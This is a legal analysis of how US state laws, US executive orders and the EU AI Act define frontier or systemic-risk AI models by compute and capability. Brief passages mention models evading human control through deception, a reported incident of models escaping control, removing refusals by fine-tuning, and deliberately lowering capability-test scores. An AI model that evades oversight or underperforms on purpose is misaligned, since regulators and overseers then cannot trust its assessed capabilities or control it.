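The statute could be read more strictly, so that a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model must count the computation used to train it originally. The threshold quantity "shall include" the original training run, and the statute doesn't say who must have carried out that run. But on this reading everybody who fine-tuned a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and the words about what the person has used would have almost no effect. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the amended RAISE Act, which has the same definition, as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers'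 models. That leaves open whether a company that heavily retrains another developer's model is covered.

If a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that originally took 1.5 × 10^26 to train, the fine-tuning costs about $20 million at Clark's rate.

| Rule | Result for the company | Fine-tuning needed before it takes on the duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Not a developer; its model is a derivative, and the original developer answers for it | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |
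| EU guidelines, if the company knows or can estimate the original compute | Not a provider | More than 5 × 10^25 operations |
| EU guidelines, if it can't | Provider of a model with systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not a frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations of its own |

In the EU, the result depends on what the company can find out about the original model. The two EU thresholds in this case differ by a factor of fifteen, and 2 × 10^25 falls between them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its parameter count, so if the developer has also published the amount of training data, the company can make a reasonable estimate of the computation used to train it. If the developer keeps the amount of training data secret, a company that modifies the model can end up with duties it would otherwise have avoided.

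In California, the modified model appears to be a frontier model, because 1.7 × 10^26 operations went into it in total. But the company that modified it isn't a frontier developer, and the original developer isn't the one releasing it, so nobody seems to have to publish a transparency report on the modified version. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible, but that would have made developers of open-weight models responsible for changes made by strangers.

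Some modifications are already much larger than a third. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A Cursor executive told users that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot described the rest as continued pre-training and "high-compute" reinforcement learning in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

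On those figures, Cursor used about three times as much computation as the base model, or nine times the Commission's threshold for modifications. If Composer 2 is general enough to be a general-purpose AI model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would be its provider under the guidelines. Whether the model is presumed to carry systemic risk depends on the total computation, including what was used to train the base model. If the base model had taken 5 × 10^24 operations, for instance, the total would be 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold for that presumption. Cursor's own share would be 1.5 × 10^25, far below the amount that would make it a frontier developer in California.

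The weakness of all these rules is that a modification that takes little computation can matter more than one that takes a lot. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind instead. They class minor fine-tuning and changes to a model's standing instructions as insubstantial, and heavy fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. Jailbreaking can take almost no computation, so their scheme covers a kind of modification that the one-third rule misses. But someone still has to decide when fine-tuning stops being minor, and a numerical threshold was meant to avoid that sort of judgment.

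Another option is to test whether the modification changes the model's behaviour. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* compares the capabilities of the original and modified versions, or their answers to individual questions, and treats compute and data as indirect evidence of change. The study is part of a series from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the expert work behind that series informed the guidelines, according to JRC (2025). Comparing behaviour tests more directly whether the change is significant, which is what the Commission wants to know, but a modifier would learn its legal status only after finishing the training.

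### Distillation

The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 was the only one of the five laws whose definition expressly included distilled models. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. At Clark's rate, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

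The clause covered a distilled model only if its parent was itself over the main threshold, so a model distilled from another distilled model was not covered. The compute cost included only the final training run, so it probably left out the cost of running the parent to produce the training examples. The act imposed duties only on "large developers", which had to meet its $100 million spending test.

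A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would therefore have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would mostly have affected the smaller versions that the biggest companies make of their own models. In the bill as first introduced in the New York Legislature, the $5 million figure was instead part of the definition of a large developer.

The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. The amending bill, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains sixteen definitions, none of which mentions distillation. This text is the Assembly's copy of the bill, for which the legislature substituted the Senate's S. 8828 in February 2026. PolicyRisk lists the signed law as chapter 96 of that year. Cooley confirms that the clause was removed. A summary in the National Law Review still lists the clause and the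 $100 million cost test, but it describes amendments that the legislature had not yet enacted.

New York lost its distillation clause when it adopted California's text, which had none. The reason seems to have been consistency with California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the final definition as conforming to the Californian one, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that closer alignment could make compliance easier for companies working in several states. Neither suggests that legislators had looked at distilled models and found them harmless.

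Under both state laws, a distilled model is normally covered only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations. There may be an exception when a developer makes the smaller model by cutting parts out of the larger one and then training what remains on the larger model's outputs. This is arguably a "material modification" of an earlier foundation model. If so, the original training run counts towards the total, and the smaller model could pass the threshold before any further training. The argument is much weaker if the developer trains the smaller model from scratch.

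Two rules in the Commission's guidelines are harder to reconcile. Suppose a provider trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It then distils a smaller version, using 10^24 operations to generate the large model's answers and 4 × 10^24 to train on them. The counting rules exclude the large model's training but include the computation used to generate the answers, since those are private synthetic data. The smaller version's total is therefore 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold.

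But the guidelines also treat whatever a provider develops from its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, "rather than giving rise to new models". They mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another. On that basis, the smaller version is the same model as its parent, which is five times over the threshold.

The annex excludes the parent's training from the count "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and this wording may resolve the conflict. If the two coincide, the parent's training already counts as pre-training, and the exclusion may only stop the provider from counting it twice. The provider's own small version would then stay in the systemic-risk class, whereas an outsider's model distilled from the same parent with the same 5 × 10^24 operations would be below the threshold.

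This reading fits the text best, though it means that two nearly identical models can be subject to different duties because different companies made them. There is some logic to that difference, since the original provider can extend its existing risk assessment of the parent to the smaller version, while an outsider may know very little about how the parent was trained. A provider could still argue from the plain words of the exclusion that its small model has a total of only 5 × 10^24, and the Commission gives no worked example that would rule this out.

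## The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Only general-purpose AI models can fall into the EU's systemic-risk class. The EU presumes that such a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the classification ultimately depends on what the model can do.

### The lower tier and the 10^23 criterion

The Act requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality" but provides no way to measure it. The European Commission concluded that it couldn't precisely list the tasks such a model must be able to perform, so its guidelines use an indicative criterion: the model was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

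The threshold of 10^23 operations is based on a recital that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. By the standard formula, training a model with a billion parameters takes 10^23 operations at about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had consulted on a lower threshold but raised it because, among its examples, academic and non-profit groups had trained the models below 10^23 purely for research. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may take benchmarks into account later.

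The Commission chose the output types because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but they can still qualify because people can use them to make many kinds of images and videos.

The criterion can include models that aren't general-purpose and miss models that are. Where it conflicts with the Act's definition, the definition prevails. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations specifically to transcribe speech. It produces text, and its training used ten times the threshold number of operations, but if transcription is all it does well, it isn't a general-purpose model. The same is true of a model that only sharpens images or only writes songs. A chess model trained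 with the same number of operations doesn't meet the criterion, because it produces none of the listed outputs.

A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model if it is exceptionally versatile for its size. The Commission gives no example of such a model, but distillation makes them more likely.

A provider decides for itself whether its model is general-purpose. If it concludes that the model isn't, it doesn't have to notify the Commission, even if training used more than 10^25 operations. For example, a transcription model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations stays out of the systemic-risk class because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. The provider of a chatbot trained with the same number of operations has to notify the Commission and argue that the model should stay out of that class.

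### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

Article 51(1), as reproduced by the European Commission, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk on either of two grounds. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

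The assessment under point (a) is supposed to rest on technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, but the Commission hadn't specified any when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. Article 51(2) makes the rule workable without them by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations meet point (a).

It is unclear how the two grounds apply to models just below the threshold. If a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and it matches the best models in the world, it is already in the class under the wording of point (a), because it has the capabilities and needs no presumption. Under the guidelines, too, duties begin as soon as a model meets either condition. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says it doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it or follow the safety and security rules unless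 it has designated their model.

The capability test is therefore the legal basis for the whole class, but it has little practical effect on models below 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission acts. This spares small developers from having to keep comparing their models with the leading ones, and it leaves the Commission to spot a highly capable model that was trained with unusually little computation.

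### Notification before the model exists

Under the final Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notification period can begin as soon as "it becomes known" that a model will meet the requirement. The December 2023 draft also allowed this early start. *Recital 112*, an explanatory paragraph reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the period can start early because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources in advance.

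The model used as an example earlier, with 6 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips, takes about 87 days to train. A company that has booked that many chips for three months knows the total before it starts, so its two-week deadline can pass before training ends, and possibly before it begins. If the deadline ran only from when training passes 10^25 operations, on the fifteenth day, the provider would have until about day 29.

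This conflicts somewhat with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A half-trained model could appear to fall under that exclusion. The Commission's answer seems to be that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, so a model that a company intends to sell already counts as a general-purpose model while it is still in training.

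Providers file notifications through a confidential platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

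### How a provider can rebut the presumption

With its notification, a provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks. The provider must produce the evidence. Under the guidelines, the arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question, so raising some doubt probably isn't enough.

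The Commission connects the capabilities presumed in Article 51 to the risks in Article 52 through the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities can't present a systemic risk in the Act's sense, so a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the most capable models.

The main evidence is benchmark results. For a model still in training, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs to predict how a larger one will perform. The Commission also strongly advises providers to send anything else that bears on capability:

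- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and its training techniques
- the types of input and output, the tools the model will use, and how much text it can handle at once

Early notification makes this harder, because a provider that notifies before pre-training has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet, and developers can't always predict which abilities will appear. The Commission has eased the problem by saying it may consider information a provider submits after notifying, and that it can allow for uncertainty in its decision and set conditions for a later reassessment.

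Safety measures don't help a provider rebut the presumption. The Commission's position is that a model poses systemic risks even if the company trains it to refuse all questions about making weapons and monitors every user, and that the company must keep assessing and mitigating those risks. The company can count the same measures towards those duties.

This is sensible, because otherwise a company could use its safeguards to escape the rules that require it to maintain them. But it makes it hard for a provider to use the other argument the guidelines mention, that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The provider would have to show that the model was safe even with every safeguard removed, and the Commission gives no example of a case that would succeed.

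The extra duties apply from the time the model meets the condition, including while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, not retroactively. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a provider with a strong case can spend months assessing risks under rules that turn out not to fit its model. But if the duties were suspended during the review, any provider could postpone them by filing a weak argument.

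Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Even after accepting them, the Commission can reverse its decision, and the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, for example because further training makes the model much more capable.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing these rules. Either way, the Commission must base its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

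Those criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of business users and registered end users. The recital on designation, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment", so no single criterion has to be met and there is no formula for combining them. The Commission can also amend the annex.

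Some of these criteria overlap with the compute threshold, since a model with many parameters and a lot of training data will usually have used a lot of compute. The criteria on benchmarks and tools add information that training compute doesn't capture. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. This could matter for a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, if it can work for hours without supervision, write software and run it on other people's computers. The annex also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, though a specialised biology model would still have to qualify as general-purpose.

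The date on which duties begin, and the way to contest them, depend on how the model entered the class.

| How the model enters the class | When the extra duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 operations, with notification | When the model meets the condition | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Training compute above 10^25 operations, designated because the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition, with a possible fine | Article 52(5) offers no reassessment for this case |
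| Designation for equivalent capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision | A request for reassessment after six months, giving new reasons |

A provider that stays below 10^25 can't be in breach of these duties before a designation, which is fair because it has no fixed number to check its model against. Once designated, it must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment, and it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

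### Reach as a separate ground

A model's capability is what it can do for any one user, and its reach is how many people and businesses depend on it. A model that can find and exploit serious software flaws may be dangerous with only 200 users, while a mediocre model can cause widespread trouble if thousands of companies have built it into their services and it fails in all of them at once.

Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The November 2023 draft used the same figure, but it is now only one factor for the Commission to weigh, and a provider doesn't have to notify anyone just because its model reaches that number.

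It isn't entirely clear whether a model could be classified as having systemic risk because of its reach alone, without high-impact capabilities. Point (b) of Article 51(1) refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that it could. An explanatory page by the European Commission also says systemic risks can come from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact". But the definition of systemic risk covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a mediocre model doesn't have those, however many businesses use it.

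Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations handles customer enquiries for 15,000 European companies but performs far below the best models. If the Commission designated it solely because of its reach, the provider could argue that the Act's definition excluded the model. The Commission could reply that this reading would make the words "or an impact" almost redundant. The Commission's reading seems slightly better, since the legislators included user numbers in the annex for some purpose, but only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

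Having few users doesn't help a provider rebut the presumption. Under the definition, a model can have a significant impact on the market through its reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, so a model with hardly any users can still qualify. Reach is also difficult to use at notification because the model may have no users yet. Reach can also change quickly even if the model stays the same, for instance when a large software company adds it to an office package.

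### A moving level and a fixed number

High-impact capabilities are relative to the most advanced models, so the level required rises whenever those models improve. The Commission states in its guidelines that it doesn't consider the term to mean a fixed level of capabilities. The threshold of 10^25 operations, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

The presumption would apply to a new model trained today with the 2.1 × 10^25 operations estimated for GPT-4, even if it had only GPT-4's abilities and so would no longer rank among the most advanced models. Its developer would have a good case for rebuttal. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so 2.1 × 10^25 operations would weigh less against the developer than 10^27 would. Poor benchmark results would strengthen the case.

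It is uncertain how far behind the "most advanced models" a model has to be. The Commission hasn't specified whether these are the best three or the best thirty, or which benchmarks decide it. A model that matches the best models in mathematics but is much worse at programming is hard to classify.

The procedure also suits new models better than ageing ones. Providers submit their arguments when they notify the Commission, which assesses whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". If a model was among the best then but has since fallen behind, its provider has no obvious next step. The right to request reassessment applies only to models that the Commission designated for equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider could argue that its model automatically left the class when it ceased to have high-impact capabilities, but the presumption continues while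 the model's cumulative training compute is above 10^25 floating-point operations, and that total never falls. The provider's best option is probably to submit new information, which the Commission has discretion to consider.

Critics can therefore argue that the threshold covers too many models, and that it covers more every year. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, while the most advanced models keep getting more capable. A growing share of the models that the law presumes to be at the frontier will be well behind it, and their providers will have to carry out risk assessments and incident reporting that legislators meant for the providers of the most advanced models.

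Rebuttal exists for these cases. A wide presumption that providers can rebut also has an advantage over a narrow rule, because the Commission hears about every model that might be dangerous and can exempt the ones that aren't. If the threshold were much higher, the Commission would have to find capable models just below it by other means.

Rebutting the presumption works better for a few unusual models than for many ordinary ones. The Act allows rebuttal only "exceptionally", but if most models above the threshold were behind the frontier, rebuttal would become routine. Each provider would have to prepare evidence, hand over technical details and comply with the duties while it waited for a decision. A large company can do this easily, but a small one may prefer to accept the classification or to stop training just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Raising the threshold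 would be simpler, and Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to do it.

The opposite objection is that a moving level lets models out too easily. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers in 2024 can still do so in 2026, even if better models have appeared since. A defender of the relative test could answer that hospitals improve their defences as well, and that an attacker would now choose a newer model anyway. That answer is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks, where defenders can use better models too, but less so for biological weapons, because vaccines and other protection take much longer to develop than an AI model.

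### The public record at the end of 2026

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It gives no date for the first list. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published list and no official record of a designation or successful rebuttal. The Commission also has not said publicly how many models have been notified by their providers.

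The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025 and held technical discussions with them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Office must therefore have some working view of which providers have such models, though outsiders can't see it.

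Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The requests also went to providers of ordinary general-purpose models, so the figure doesn't show how many companies provide models with systemic risk. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* notes that the Commission didn't name the recipients and left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, so the figure isn't a complete count of providers either.

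The Commission appointed the scientific panel's members in June 2026, ten months after the providers' duties began, so until then it could designate models only on its own initiative. The panel has since contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped human control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no qualified alert. The questions cover changes to the companies' risk assessments, which suggests that the Commission regards both as providers of systemic-risk models, although it hasn't published a classification of either.

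Some older models may not have entered the process yet. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Because the Commission treats all versions from one provider's large pre-training run as the same model, a version released under a new name in late 2026 can still qualify for the 2027 deadline. Outsiders often can't tell whether a release qualifies, since companies don't always reveal which pre-training run it came from.

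Much of the system therefore depends on what providers report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups that asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including claims about compute. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that even the meaning of "frontier" depends partly on providers' own criteria. A published list would let outsiders compare the Commission's classifications with independent compute estimates, but it wouldn't show why a model was missing. The provider might have rebutted the presumption, reported a total below 10^25, or failed to notify.

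## American definitions by what a model can do

EU law bases its systemic-risk class on capability but mostly uses compute to identify the models in it. American officials and legislators have also tried to define models by what they can do, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, early versions of California's SB 1047, and an order President Trump signed in June 2026.

### The dual-use foundation model

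Section 3(k) of Biden's order, as the Federal Register printed it, set five conditions for a "dual-use foundation model", and a model had to meet all of them:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning to predict hidden parts of the data instead of learning from answers that people have labelled.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
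- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Most large language models met the conditions on data, self-supervision and range of use, so the condition on dangerous tasks was the one that would have distinguished between them. The order gave three examples of such tasks, though others could count too. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. It might also evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

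Adding safeguards did not take a model out of the definition. A chatbot that refused every question about nerve agents still qualified if the underlying model could give useful answers. The European Commission later took a similar position, which is sound because users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

The parameter count was the only numerical condition, and it was imprecise, since "at least tens of billions" could mean ten billion or twenty. It also excluded small models regardless of their abilities, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a dangerous larger one. The definition set no benchmark or score for the dangerous tasks and named no official to decide, so two honest developers could have tested the same model and disagreed about whether it qualified.

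This vagueness did little harm because the order required reports on "potential" dual-use foundation models, and the interim compute thresholds determined which models those were. A developer had to report a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations even if it turned out to be harmless, but didn't have to report a dangerous chatbot that fitted section 3(k) if it was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

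Companies that had to report had to include red-team results, so capability mattered again at that stage. The order also used the definition to set the subject of a study, where vagueness is much less of a problem than in a legal duty. It directed the Commerce Department to consult on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights.

### SB 1047's similar-performance clause

SB 1047 originally gave capability a much larger role. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still be covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model above that threshold. The clause was meant to account for more efficient training, which allows increasingly capable models to stay below a fixed threshold.

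The introduced bill referred to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Under a literal reading, a model trained with ten times as many operations in 2025 would not have met the compute test. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, the drafters had meant to take out the phrase, and Senator Wiener had agreed to remove it.

The version that the Senate passed in May reintroduced the year in a more useful way, as part of a performance benchmark. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the year. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

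The year used for comparison makes a large difference. If the definition names no year, a model is compared with what 10^26 operations can achieve at the time, and that level rises as training methods improve. A developer using 3 × 10^25 operations and ordinary methods would always fall short of it. If the comparison is with 2024, the level stays fixed and the compute needed to reach it falls. For illustration, the table assumes that this compute falls by two-thirds each year, and it uses Clark's 2024 cost estimate.

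| Year | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | Cost at Clark's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million |

Cheaper computing would lower the costs further. Opponents of the clause objected that its coverage would widen every year as costs fell. A bill aimed at a few very large companies could have applied within three years to a start-up whose model was far behind the frontier.

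Their other objection was that developers couldn't know in advance whether the clause covered them. The bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to test. A developer would have had to forecast its model's benchmark scores and compare them with those of a model trained with 10^26 operations. As far as outsiders could tell, nobody had trained such a model when Wiener introduced the bill. The bill referred to "commonly used" benchmarks without naming any. A developer that guessed wrong and broke the rules would have risked a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

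Supporters of the clause had a good argument for letting coverage widen. If a model at the 2024 level can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so when it costs $4 million to train, and by then many more people can afford to train one. But this argument holds only if models at that level are dangerous, which nobody could know in early 2024. If they aren't, the clause would have covered more small developers every year for no benefit.

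Their answer on uncertainty was weaker. Under the clause, a developer's expectation had to be reasonable but didn't have to be correct, and a company planning to use 10^24 operations in 2024 could be confident that the bill didn't cover its model. Courts also couldn't order a developer to delete a model or shut it down unless it had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. These points would have reassured developers far below the threshold but not those near it, and the clause would have brought more developers near it over time.

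### The limited duty exemption

The bill's best protection for developers of harmless models was an exemption, called a "positive safety determination" in the March 2024 version and a "limited duty exemption" in a later one. A developer qualified if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability". The developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider how others might modify the model after training.

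A capability was hazardous if it could enable one of the following harms, and the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
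- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

A developer had to consider the exemption before it started training. If it believed the model qualified, it certified this to a new state office under penalty of perjury and gave its reasons. If not, it had to set up cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a safety protocol before training, then test the finished model to see whether it qualified. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

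A developer could also claim the exemption for a model it expected to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than an already exempt model, and to be no more capable in general. This would have reduced the burden of the widening coverage, because once one model at the 2024 level had qualified, developers of weaker models could have relied on the comparison. But they would still have had to file a sworn certificate, and a developer whose model did slightly better than the exempt one on a single benchmark couldn't have used the comparison.

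The June 2024 amendments removed the similar-performance clause and added a $100 million cost threshold. This change meant that, as training became more efficient, the bill would have covered fewer models of a given strength rather than more, but it also made the rule much clearer for developers.

The final version also omitted the limited duty exemption. The exemption was less necessary once the cost condition excluded small developers, and critics had attacked the threat of perjury charges. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than proving that it has one, since testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

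Because the final text removed the exemption, a company that spent $150 million and used more than 10^26 operations on a model that was good only at generating video would have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit, even if it could show that the model was harmless. In the EU, a provider in that position can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

### The covered frontier model of 2026

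President Trump returned to a capability test with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order doesn't define its term "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Instead, it gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to be covered.

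The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether to designate a model after consulting other officials. The NSA handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

This test is much narrower than section 3(k) because it measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The test is broader in another respect. The order sets no minimum number of parameters or operations, so a small, efficient model can qualify if it is good enough at cyberattacks.

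Participation in the scheme is voluntary for developers. They can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners, who might run hospitals, banks or other critical services and would use the model to strengthen their defences. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or any requirement for approval before release.

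The designation itself isn't optional, however. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA assigns it using a classified benchmark that developers "can't see or contest". His objection matters little while the designation carries no duties, but it would matter a great deal if Congress attached duties to it or customers began to treat it as a warning.

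### What the government adopted in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the framework to selected companies the next day. Axios later reported that they didn't let anyone scan or photograph it. The public therefore knows the definition only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

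Those people told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Fortune (2026) reported a similar account from a person familiar with the briefing.

If these reports are right, the framework adds two conditions that aren't in the order. The model must be state of the art, so it could drop out of the definition as newer models overtake it, much as in the EU. The developer must also keep the weights private, so an open-weight model with the same hacking abilities would fall outside the framework, even though its developer can't withdraw it after release.

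The exclusion of open models makes more sense if the framework is mainly a way to cooperate with companies that want a good relationship with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the advisory firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. But the exclusion also applies to American open-weight models, whose developers might well have cooperated. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

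In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but didn't name the companies taking part (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The government doesn't appear to have publicly designated any model.

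The administration's best-known interventions came before the framework was ready. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed that it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and the administration then cleared it for wide release, Axios reported on 8 July.

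The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. Either way, they show that officials could restrict a model without first deciding whether it met a definition. The classified benchmark wasn't due until August, and the Commerce Department tested GPT-5.6 rather than the NSA.

### Certainty, timing and gaming

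The three capability tests would have created different problems for developers. The last row's details on the exclusion of open models and the timing of submissions come from press reports.

| Test | Can the developer know the result? | When? | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model, Executive Order 14110 | Only by its own judgement, since the order sets no score | Mostly after training | Build a capable model with fewer parameters |
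| Similar-performance clause, SB 1047 | Only as a forecast, using benchmarks that the bill didn't name | Before training | Make a low forecast |
| Covered frontier model, Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if it asks the government and gets an answer | Shortly before release | Stay out of the scheme, or release the weights |

A legal threshold based on capability gives developers a reason to want low benchmark scores, although they usually want high ones. A tester can easily lower a model's scores by writing poor prompts, giving it no tools, or stopping after a few attempts. Section 3(k) made this harder by counting abilities that someone could easily add to a model, and SB 1047's exemption did so by making developers consider what outside experts could achieve with fine-tuning. In both cases, though, the developer did most of the testing and had an interest in the result.

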